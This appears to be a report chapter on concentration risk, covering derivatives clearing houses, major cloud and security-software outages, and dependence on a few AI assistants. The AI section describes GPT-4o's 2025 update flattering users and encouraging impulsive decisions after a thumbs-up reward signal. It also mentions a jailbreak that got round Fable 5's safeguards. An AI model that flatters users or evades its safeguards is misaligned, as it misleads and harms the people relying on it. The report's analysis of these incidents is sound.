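The row for two clearing houses assumes that the halves are independent. Ten dealers are too few for clearing one class to reduce total exposure, and splitting that class raises the total further. Putting everything in one clearing house cuts a dealer's total exposure by two thirds, but it triples the largest exposure to any one counterparty and gives every dealer the same counterparty. Duffie and Zhu warn that any success in reducing average exposure brings more concentration risk. In the published version (2011), they state that clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always leaves more exposure than clearing them all in one.

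In practice, classes of contracts differ in risk, so Duffie and Zhu also calculated how large a class must be for clearing it to help. With eight dealers, the expected exposure on that class must be at least 88% of the exposure on all the others combined. With 26 dealers, the threshold falls to about 42%, and they doubted that credit default swaps reached even that level.

*Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (Cont and Kokholm, 2013) found a stronger case for clearing by allowing the classes to differ in risk and to be correlated. If classes are correlated, a dealer that owes money on one tends to owe it on the others too, so netting across classes cancels less exposure and less is lost by clearing one class separately. In the example above, a correlation of just 0.1 between classes reverses the result, and clearing one class lowers expected exposure from $950 million to $938 million. The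 basic condition is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular clearing house helps, although one clearing house is still better than several.

### What splitting clearing costs

Some of these costs are visible in the swaps market. After CME began competing with LCH, banks started to quote different prices for the same swap depending on where it would be cleared. If clients mostly buy at one clearing house and sell at the other, the banks in between hold positions that would cancel at a single clearing house but need collateral at both. According to Patel, the price gap on ten-year swaps peaked in 2018 at about 0.035 percentage points, or $35,000 a year on a $100 million swap. In March 2026 it was 0.0085 percentage points, or $8,500 a year.

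Competition also reduced the safety margin. LCH had set initial margin to cover the worst loss in its historical data. CME adopted the 99.7% level in 2011, and LCH later lowered its own standard, though not quite as far. In Patel's simplified example, the changes reduce the deposit on a swap by 23% at CME and 12% at LCH, compared with covering the worst loss. Both clearing houses stayed above the legal minimum, so the weakening was modest, but two competing clearing houses can each be less safe than one without a rival.

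Splitting clearing among several houses would help more if they failed independently, but they share most of their important members. In 2016, Hester Peirce listed the members of four American clearing services in *Derivatives Clearinghouses*, and nine firms belonged to all four. If one of those firms failed, all four services would have to sell its contracts at once, probably to the same few buyers.

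### Does clearing remove losses or move them?

Pirrong argues that netting protects derivatives traders largely at the expense of a failed firm's other creditors. In an example from *A Bill of Goods*, firm B has made $500 million on contracts with A and lost $1 billion on contracts with C. B also has $1 billion of other assets and owes other creditors $750 million. B fails because its debts exceed its assets by $250 million.

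| | Without clearing ($ million) | With clearing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid on the $1 billion owed to C | 857 | 900 |
| Paid on the $750 million owed to other creditors | 643 | 600 |
| Total loss | 250 | 250 |

Without clearing, all of B's creditors share the $500 million from A in the bankruptcy. With clearing, the money goes first towards B's debt on the derivatives, so the other creditors lose about $43 million more, though the total loss is the same. (The default fund may pay the rest of what C is owed, in which case the other members of the clearing house lose $100 million.) B's other creditors may include money market funds, which investors can leave at a day's notice. If these funds expect to be paid last, they have more reason to pull their money out of a struggling bank, which could cause it to fail.

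The example starts after B has failed, so it can't show whether clearing would prevent C from failing next, which was the main benefit in the ring of three firms. Pirrong accepts that derivatives traders have less reason to run when clearing protects them, and concludes that the overall effect on the financial system could be positive or negative.

Peirce goes further and wants to end the legal requirement to clear. Some contracts are too unusual for a clearing house to price well, and the law may require them to be cleared anyway. If a dominant clearing house failed, there might be no other to clear its contracts, and Dodd–Frank did not explicitly let regulators suspend the requirement in an emergency. Trading in those contracts would then stop, and Peirce expects the government would face great pressure to pay for a rescue.

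Chang is more willing to accept large clearing houses. Regulators try to stop any bank from becoming too big to fail, yet they have encouraged clearing houses to grow to that size. Chang sees no real inconsistency in this, because a clearing house, unlike a bank, needs to be large to do its job. Chang worries that the big banks that control a clearing house can use it to shut out competitors, and proposes a remedy from antitrust law.

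The official case for clearing also has limits. BIS studied 583 European and American banks and found that those in countries with more central clearing were less likely to see a sharp rise in their risk of default between 2007 and 2009. However, the protection was weaker where the clearing houses handled derivatives, the contracts the new laws cover, and where banks owned the clearing house. In their review *The Economics of Central Clearing*, Menkveld and Vuillemey (2021) see a role for regulators in bringing traders together in one place, but also point out that a clearing house may need public support in a crisis, and that expecting such support encourages it to take more risk.

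Clearing has probably lowered the expected loss from one bank's failure, since the bank's own collateral now covers most of what it owes on derivatives. It is much less clear that clearing has lowered the expected loss from a crisis in which several large banks fail together.

### How margin calls drain cash

Collateral protects a clearing house by making members raise cash quickly, and they have to raise the most when markets are falling. Suppose a bank has $2 billion of initial margin at a clearing house and prices start to move three times as much each day. The clearing house's model may raise the requirement to $6 billion, so the bank must find another $4 billion within days, even if it hasn't lost anything on its contracts. If it sells bonds to get the money, bond prices fall, and other members face larger losses and further demands for collateral.

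Variation margin only moves cash from losers to winners, but it can still cause a shortage of cash. Peirce notes that clearing houses may collect from members several times a day and usually pay out only once. Even a well-hedged firm can run short, because it can't use a $50 million gain on a bond to pay a margin call unless someone will buy the bond or lend against it that day. Pirrong compares these fixed and frequent payments to the tight coupling that Perrow saw in dangerous machinery.

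During the stock market crash of October 1987, margin calls from American clearing houses were so large, and some payments so late, that banks became reluctant to lend. The economist Ben Bernanke, who later led the Federal Reserve, thought the calls were sensible, but Peirce quotes him as saying that critics blamed them for "draining liquidity from the system". The Federal Reserve kept payments moving by supplying cash and persuading banks to keep lending. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, clearing houses around the world raised their initial margin requirements by about $300 billion.

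A clearing house can therefore make a crisis worse without failing or making a mistake. Raising margins is the right way for a clearing house to protect its own members, but it takes cash from banks that everyone else is relying on. Private contracts with daily margin have the same problem. Contracts without margin avoid it but leave one side exposed if the other fails.

### Clearing houses that failed or came close

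Duffie and Zhu list three clearing-house failures: Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. All three were small by today's standards.

In Hong Kong, traders had bought large numbers of futures on the local stock index. When share prices crashed in October 1987, many could not or would not pay their losses, and both the stock and futures exchanges closed for four days. The company that guaranteed the futures had capital of HK$15 million. The government and a group of banks and brokers arranged HK$2 billion in loans, then another HK$2 billion after the index fell a third on the day trading resumed. The guarantor drew about HK$1.8 billion (US$230 million), or 120 times its capital. The exchange, the clearing house and the guarantor were separate organisations, and none took full responsibility for checking how much risk the traders built up.

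Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm survived its worst loss because it had the layers of protection that Hong Kong lacked. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trading with his own money, had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 they moved apart 17 times as much as on a normal day, and he could not meet the margin call. Selling his contracts led to a loss €114 million greater than his collateral. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million from its own capital, and the other members covered the remaining €107 million through the default fund, using almost two thirds of it.

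The members had to replace that money within days, although they had no part in the trade. They had paid 15 times as much as Nasdaq, which had set the margin and admitted Aas as a member. In 2021 Sweden's financial regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor, roughly €30 million, for failings in how it had managed the risk.

These cases show how clearing houses get into trouble, but they can't tell us how often a giant such as LCH would fail.

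### What supervisors require in return

Governments let clearing houses become so large only if they meet stricter rules. Under international standards from 2012, initial margin must cover at least 99% of possible price moves over the time needed to deal with a failed member. A clearing house must also test its resources against extreme but plausible market conditions. Most must be able to survive the failure of their largest member. Those that operate in several major countries or clear especially risky contracts must be able to survive their two largest members failing at once.

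If a clearing house had 30 members, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, three or more would fail in the same year only about once in 300 years. But large banks tend to get into trouble together, so the true risk is higher. European regulators therefore also run stress tests on many clearing houses at once. In these tests, a bank that belongs to several clearing houses fails at all of them.

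Someone has to pay for a clearing house's extra resources. In September 2026 the SEC delayed its decision on a fund that the main Treasury clearing house wants to set up in case a member goes bankrupt. Smaller brokers had complained that they would be paying for the largest members' risks, according to Law360's *Treasury Clearinghouse's Stress Fund Delayed By SEC Review*.

A recovery plan sets out how a clearing house would keep operating after it has used up its default fund. The clearing house can call for more money from members, usually up to a fixed limit. It can also pay members with gains only part of what they are owed, or cancel some contracts. These powers let it cover almost any loss from a member's failure, but only by passing the loss to members during a crisis. BIS cites simulations in which clearing houses cut payments to members with gains and few other firms failed as a result,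 although the outcome depended on how strong the members were initially.

If recovery fails, the authorities use a resolution plan to keep essential clearing going while they replace the managers, share out the losses or move the contracts elsewhere. In 2014, Chang complained that the United States had a clear plan for lending to a clearing house that was short of cash but none for one that was insolvent. Britain and the European Union have since given their authorities specific powers to take over a failing clearing house. No authority has yet had to use a resolution plan on a large clearing house. Moving a large clearing house's contracts would be especially hard, because the economies of scale that made it dominant may have left no rival big enough to take them.

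## Shared software and cloud services

A business that moves its computing to a cloud provider, which rents out machines in its own data centres, makes much the same trade-off as a bank that joins a clearing house. Ordinary failures become rarer, but the worst ones affect every customer at once.

Shared services do offer better protection. A dental practice with one server can lose a day's work when a disk fails, and may go months without installing a security fix because nobody there has that job. A large provider has engineers on duty all night and spare machines in several buildings. A security company can also use an attack on one customer to protect the others. If thieves try a new method on a bank in Singapore, the company can write a rule to detect it and send it to a hospital in Ohio the same day. But a mistake can reach every customer just as quickly through the same channel.

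### Many small outages or one large one

Suppose 1,000 firms run their own systems, and each is down for 10 hours a year at random times. They then all move to one supplier that is also down for 10 hours a year.

| | 1,000 separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hours down per firm per year | 10 | 10 |
| Total firm-hours lost per year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Time per year with ten or more firms down at once | about 11 seconds | 10 hours |
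| Yearly harm, if each hour's harm is the square of the number of firms down | about 21,000 | 10,000,000 |

If the harm from outages adds up across systems, moving to a shared supplier reduces the total as long as the supplier is down for less than 10 hours a year. If harm grows with the square of the number of systems down at once, the supplier would have to cut its downtime to 77 seconds a year to do no more harm than the separate systems.

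The right assumption depends on what the firms do. If one pharmacy's computers fail, its customers can go to another, but an outage at every pharmacy leaves people without medicine. For paperwork, a shared outage may do less harm than separate outages totaling the same number of hours. A lawyer who misses a deadline will probably get an extension if the court's email is down too.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

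The American security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' computers and detects attacks. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor and block more but where a fault crashes the whole machine. Microsoft's certification programme tests each new version of the sensor, but CrowdStrike also sends out small files of detection rules between versions. These files count as data rather than code, so they can go out much faster.

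CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through four steps:

1. In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels between Windows programs. Its definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first rules had a wildcard in the 21st place, meaning that any value would do. The sensor therefore never tried to read it.
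3. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st place. The program that checks rules before release assumed that the sensor would have 21 inputs, and approved them.
4. The sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of its list into invalid memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had run a stress test and 12 automated test cases, and several earlier rule files had worked without trouble. None of this showed how the software would handle the 21st input, much as the long record of earlier 737s did not show how MCAS would behave.

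Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed, less than 1% of the total, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the affected machines were crashing as they started up, often before they could download the correction. Some recovered after repeated restarts, but someone had to start each of the others in a special mode, delete the file and, if the disk was encrypted, enter a 48-digit recovery key. At 15 minutes each, repairing all 8.5 million by hand would take more than two million hours. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

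The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its loss at $500 million.

Customers bought this software for protection, so a safety measure both created the shared unit of failure and caused the crash. It is harder to establish whether the software lowered expected loss. IBM put the average cost of a data breach in 2024 at $4.88 million, so $5.4 billion equals about 1,100 breaches. CrowdStrike had about 29,000 customers, so the software would offset that loss if it had prevented one average breach for every 26 of them. The number of breaches needed is actually higher, because the $5.4 billion excludes losses by smaller and foreign customers, but preventing that many still seems attainable over several years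 of use.

### Amazon's missing address, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began in its database service, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS has so many machines that it needs software to keep its DNS records up to date. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program, in separate zones, update the records to match.

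According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one copy of the software was running unusually slowly. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then got stuck. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other copy, which was clearing away old plans, deleted the one now in use, leaving the record for DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia empty. The software could not repair the record, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

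AWS had three copies so that losing one wouldn't matter, but all three wrote to the same record, and the outage happened because two were working at once.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half. The system that starts new virtual servers holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and needs DynamoDB to renew it. When the database came back, so many leases had lapsed that they expired again before the system could finish renewing them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, new servers went into service before their network settings had reached them. They failed their health checks, and automatic systems removed working capacity.

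Servers already running in Virginia stayed up, and customers with copies of their databases in other regions could use the copies. But the failure also affected some customers who kept nothing in Virginia. Some could not sign in to manage their systems in other regions. Redshift, a data-analysis service, rejected some users' credentials in every region because a defect made it look up user groups in Virginia. AWS moved its support centre to another region as planned, but faulty account data then blocked customers from opening a support case.

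The losses may have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*, which covers a failure at a rival cloud the following week.

### Cloudflare's oversized file, November 2025

Many websites put Cloudflare's network between themselves and their visitors to deliver pages faster and filter out attacks. Part of the service uses machine learning to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. Cloudflare sends the list of traits used in this scoring to every machine on the network every few minutes, because attackers keep changing their methods.

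On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. The change caused a program that built a list of traits to receive duplicate entries. The resulting file normally held about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past a fixed limit of 200, and the software that handles traffic crashed when it read the file. Cloudflare (2025) dates the first errors to around 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and every service had recovered by 17:06.

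Engineers spent most of the first three hours diagnosing the problem. They were updating the database gradually, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one, and it kept recovering and failing again. They suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, went down by coincidence. Many customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Cloudflare's own test for telling people from bots.

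Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic software at the time. The old and new versions were different programs, but both failed because they read the same file. The new one returned errors, while the old one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away real people.

Cloudflare said the outage was its worst since 2019, and that no other outage in those six years had stopped most of its core traffic. That is a good record, but it makes the next failure harder to prepare for. Another outage followed on 5 December, according to ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company. Cloudflare said this one disrupted about 28% of web traffic on its network for 25 minutes, after engineers rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in a common web-programming tool.

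### A day without email, November 2026

The largest cloud failure of 2026 hit Microsoft 365, which includes the email service Exchange Online. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, put the number of users without email at 450 million. That is probably a maximum, since severity varied by region and some people had partial access.

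The cause was an update that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, through which users reach their mailboxes. Under heavy load, the update could make processes block one another until the server froze. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had used less powerful machines. The update had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

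Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that then coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the same gateway, and North America was at its daily peak. Without the bug, the gateway could have handled all three. According to a preliminary report, nearly 14% of capacity was missing, which alone would raise the load on each remaining server by 16%.

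When a server froze, its users automatically moved to healthy servers, which then froze too. Power lines fail in the same way when they take on a neighbour's load. Within two hours more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, leaving each of the others with about five times its normal share. Restarted servers froze again under the waiting traffic. According to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the barriers between regions "did not stop the cascading failure" because of a separate fault.

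Some emails never reached their recipients, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the victims ranged from police departments and schools to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet a day is only 0.27% of a year, and a small firm running its own mail server could easily be without email for that long. Many customers may therefore have had working email for at least as much of the year as they would have had on their own, but they lost it on the same day as many of the people they might have written to.

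### The monoculture debate

In September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers, seven security specialists led by Dan Geer published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. More than 90% of desktop computers ran Windows, so an attacker who found one flaw could use it against nearly all of them. The specialists compared this to a monoculture, a region that grows a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. They also argued that Microsoft had tied its programs closely together to keep customers, making the software more complex and so more likely to have flaws. They proposed, among other remedies, that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

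A trade association that included Microsoft's rivals published the paper, and Geer lost his job at a security firm that worked for Microsoft, but neither fact affects whether the argument is right.

The main reply is that several systems cost more to secure and patch than one. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, largely accepted this in a 2010 essay. An organisation running half Windows and half Linux needs experts in both, and Schneier thought one system that experts had locked down was far safer than two run by less skilled people. Two systems also add little variety compared with the hundreds of kinds of potato in South America. Identical copies of Windows run behind different firewalls and with different settings, so even the largest worms reached only a small share of them.

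The arithmetic from the start of this report shows where the two sides part. Suppose N computers run one system, which has a probability p of a disastrous flaw in a year. If they are split evenly between two systems, each with probability q, and harm grows as the number of computers lost raised to the power a, splitting reduces expected harm only if:

2q × (N/2)^a < p × N^a, which means q < p × 2^(a−1)

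With a = 1, splitting does harm if it makes the systems even slightly less secure. With a = 2, it helps as long as each system is less than twice as likely to have a disastrous flaw. Geer's side was thinking mainly of national disasters, while its critics were mainly people running an organisation's computers on a budget, so each side may have been right about its own problem.

The CrowdStrike crash supports Geer in part. Machines running Linux or macOS don't use the faulty file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. But more than 99% of Windows machines also kept working. The monoculture that mattered was the security software, and an organisation could have kept half its Windows machines running by using a different supplier's product on them.

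Variety can also cause failures. On 13 November 2026 a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. The contractor L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to a headline that Haranas cites.

### Limiting the damage from a bad update

Staged release means installing an update on a small share of machines first, waiting, and moving to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. If CrowdStrike had begun with 0.1% of the machines that crashed, the faulty rule would have crashed about 8,500 instead of 8.5 million.

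The method works less well for rare faults. If an update crashes one machine in 10,000, a first group of 8,500 has only a 57% chance of containing at least one crash, and engineers may attribute a single crash to something else. A group of 85,000 is almost certain to contain several. A group of any size will miss the fault if the conditions that trigger it don't occur during the wait. Microsoft released its July update gradually over several weeks, but the heavy load that exposed the bug came in November.

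Waiting also leaves customers exposed, because a detection rule that takes a day to reach everyone leaves most of them without its protection for that day. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare therefore sent some files everywhere at once, even though they released other software more cautiously. AI has made the choice harder by finding thousands of software flaws for companies to patch. Deutscher reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, linked the outages of November 2026 to patching "on much larger scale". That explanation doesn't fit Microsoft's outage very well, because the faulty update had been in place since July.

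Automatic rollback restores the previous version when error rates rise. It works only if the supplier has a working earlier version, as Airbus had for the A320, and the customer's machine can still receive it. CrowdStrike's customers' machines crashed before they could receive one. Microsoft's tools could not quickly undo a change from months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on the second day, 15 hours into the outage, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

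| Company | Changes after the failure |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Releases rule files in stages; lets customers choose when and where to install them; checks the number of inputs |
| AWS | Switched off the address software worldwide until it could fix it; limits how much capacity failed health checks can remove; tests recovery of the system that starts servers |
| Cloudflare | Checks its own files as strictly as customers' input; adds switches to turn off a feature everywhere; plans gradual release of settings |
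| Microsoft | Restored the earlier code on its gateways; has further repairs planned into 2027 |

After its December outage, Cloudflare adopted the plan for gradual release, calling it "Fail Small". Most of these changes keep the single supplier and are meant to reduce the number of its customers that a fault reaches.

Regional isolation has the same aim. A cloud provider runs separate copies of its services in different regions of the world and divides each region into zones with their own buildings and power. In March 2026 drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers moved their work to other data centres. In October a cable fault cut power to one of the three zones in Google's London region, disrupting services for about six hours and affecting banks, courts and hospitals.

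Isolation fails when something outside the boundary depends on something inside it, as Redshift depended on Virginia. AWS also divides some services within a region into smaller, separate copies called cells. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event* describes nearly seven hours of disruption in July 2024 that came from a single cell. The disruption spread well beyond that cell because other AWS services relied on it.

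Spare capacity is the other limit. Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, built differently so that they are unlikely to share a flaw. Microsoft Teams can switch between them, but Exchange Online cannot, because it carries more traffic than the second gateway could handle.

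## A few AI models used by very many people

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs in data centres and can go down, just as Microsoft's email did. It can also keep running but give the same bad advice to everyone who asks, which is harder to notice. In both cases, the size of the failure depends on how many people and companies rely on the same few systems.

### How concentrated AI use is

OpenAI's ChatGPT has the most users. The research firm Sacra reports that it had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by early November 2026. In February it had 900 million, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Google's parent company announced in October that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)). This figure may not be comparable with ChatGPT's, because Google's earlier counts were monthly.

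Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives estimates of visits to the websites of seven large assistants.

| Assistant | February 2025 | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 76.5% | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini (Google) | 5.6% | 14.0% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1.4% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Three others | 4.5% | 6.3% | 3.4% |

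Between October 2025 and October 2026, the three largest assistants' combined share of visits went from 94% to 93%, but visits became more evenly split among them. If each assistant is equally likely to fail and harm grows with the square of the number of visits affected, this change would have cut expected harm by 29% had total visits stayed the same. But total visits grew by 27%, so expected harm rose by about 14%.

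Counts of web visits leave out phone apps, where much of Gemini's use happens, and the seven assistants don't include Meta AI or large Chinese services such as Doubao. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* uses a different company's data and puts ChatGPT at 46.4% in May 2026, compared with Momentic's 53.7% for the same month.

For businesses, the best regular figures come from Ramp, which issues company payment cards. It can see what more than 85,000 American businesses buy, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the assistant Grok. Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of those that bought AI, must have paid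 both Anthropic and OpenAI. In February, Kharazian (2026) had put the overlap at 16%. A second subscription is a first step towards being able to switch work over in an emergency, but it doesn't mean that a company could do so.

Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) points out that Ramp's customers tend to be early adopters and that its figures leave out employees who use free tools. Other measures rank the companies differently. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, surveyed firms that build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Of the 162 firms that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent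 on building AI models into their own software, and OpenAI 27%. In both surveys, two or three companies have about two thirds of the market.

Use is less concentrated by model than by company, because each company sells several models. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 25% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought, and Anthropic's Fable 5 for 6%, according to *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (方, 2026).

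The unit of failure therefore depends on where the fault lies.

| Layer | What one fault can reach | Incident described below |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Every product that uses the model | GPT-4o, April 2025; Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Provider | All of one company's models | ChatGPT and Claude, September 2026 |
| Data centre | Every company that runs models there | SpaceXAI's Memphis site, September 2026 |
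| Chip | Every company that uses the same design | None |

A flaw in a widely used chip, or in the software that controls it, could in principle affect several competing providers at once. Chip sales are a poor guide to this risk because a company can run one model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon and Google, which both design their own chips, so it is probably less exposed than a company that relies on a single design.

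### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. In a short passage on single points of failure, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now depend on a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese. A fault in one model can therefore spread to several industries at once. They add that models from different developers may have the same weaknesses.

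They also explain that such faults are hard to catch because neither the developer nor a regulator can see everything customers have built on a model, so nobody can test it in all those settings before release. Repairing the model afterwards disrupts the people who rely on it. As more industries adopt AI, there are more places where it can fail.

The passage gives no estimate of how often such failures happen or how much they cost. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a section on the subject and noted that there was little research on predicting or preventing single points of failure. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the newest capabilities and gives the subject much less space.

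### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The cause was a change in training. During training, a model answers sample questions, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

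The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required before a launch measured flattery. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway because the results from the evaluations and the user trial were positive.

The trial with users had little chance of catching the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that had helped to cause the flattery. A larger trial would not have helped, because the additional ratings would have shared the same error. A staged release would have exposed the fault in the CrowdStrike update, since the first machines to receive it would have crashed, but it could miss a fault like flattery because the first users were pleased with the model.

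By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it still had a version that worked.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Fewer received the faulty version, because some chose another model or didn't use ChatGPT on those days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas, but nobody has counted the people it harmed. If the update led one user in 100,000 to make a seriously bad decision, that would be up to 5,000 people. A trial with 100,000 users would have included about one of them,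 and OpenAI would probably not have noticed.

OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic had released one powerful model in two forms. Mythos 5 had strong hacking abilities and was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

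Anthropic said the order forced it to switch both models off for everyone. A company can block visitors from a particular country fairly easily, but it rarely knows its users' citizenship. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Officials told Anthropic they acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method unlocked the hacking abilities in only one specific case, and that the same method would get similar help from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order didn't cover.

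The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the export-control law of 2018 as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for anything that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but had never used them to keep a product from every foreigner.

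*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on protocols for future models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

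Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 had reached "hundreds of millions of people". That seems high for direct users, because Claude's website had 119 million visitors in September, according to Momentic. The figure may include people who used the model through a phone app or another company's product. Most users could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor, so each person probably lost little. Claude's web traffic stayed about level from May to September.

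Spare computing capacity could not have kept Fable 5 running, because the problem was with its legal permission. This kind of problem can also affect more than one company at once. While Fable 5 was off, OpenAI was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. For part of June, one government was therefore restricting the newest models of two competing companies. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A business that had bought from both companies as a precaution would have lost access to the best model from each, though it would have kept the older ones.

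### Three outages on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within about four hours. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Some people also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google had not confirmed an outage.

| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:23 a.m. | Anthropic reports errors in Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 |
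| 6:30 a.m. | Grok goes down |
| about 7:30 a.m. | ChatGPT users begin reporting problems |
| 7:43 a.m. | Start of a routing error at OpenAI, by its own account |
| 8:17 a.m. | OpenAI installs a fix, but errors return later |
| 9:16 a.m. | Anthropic's outage ends |
| 9:15 or 9:55 a.m. | OpenAI's outage ends (reports differ) |
| about 10:00 a.m. | Grok's outage ends |

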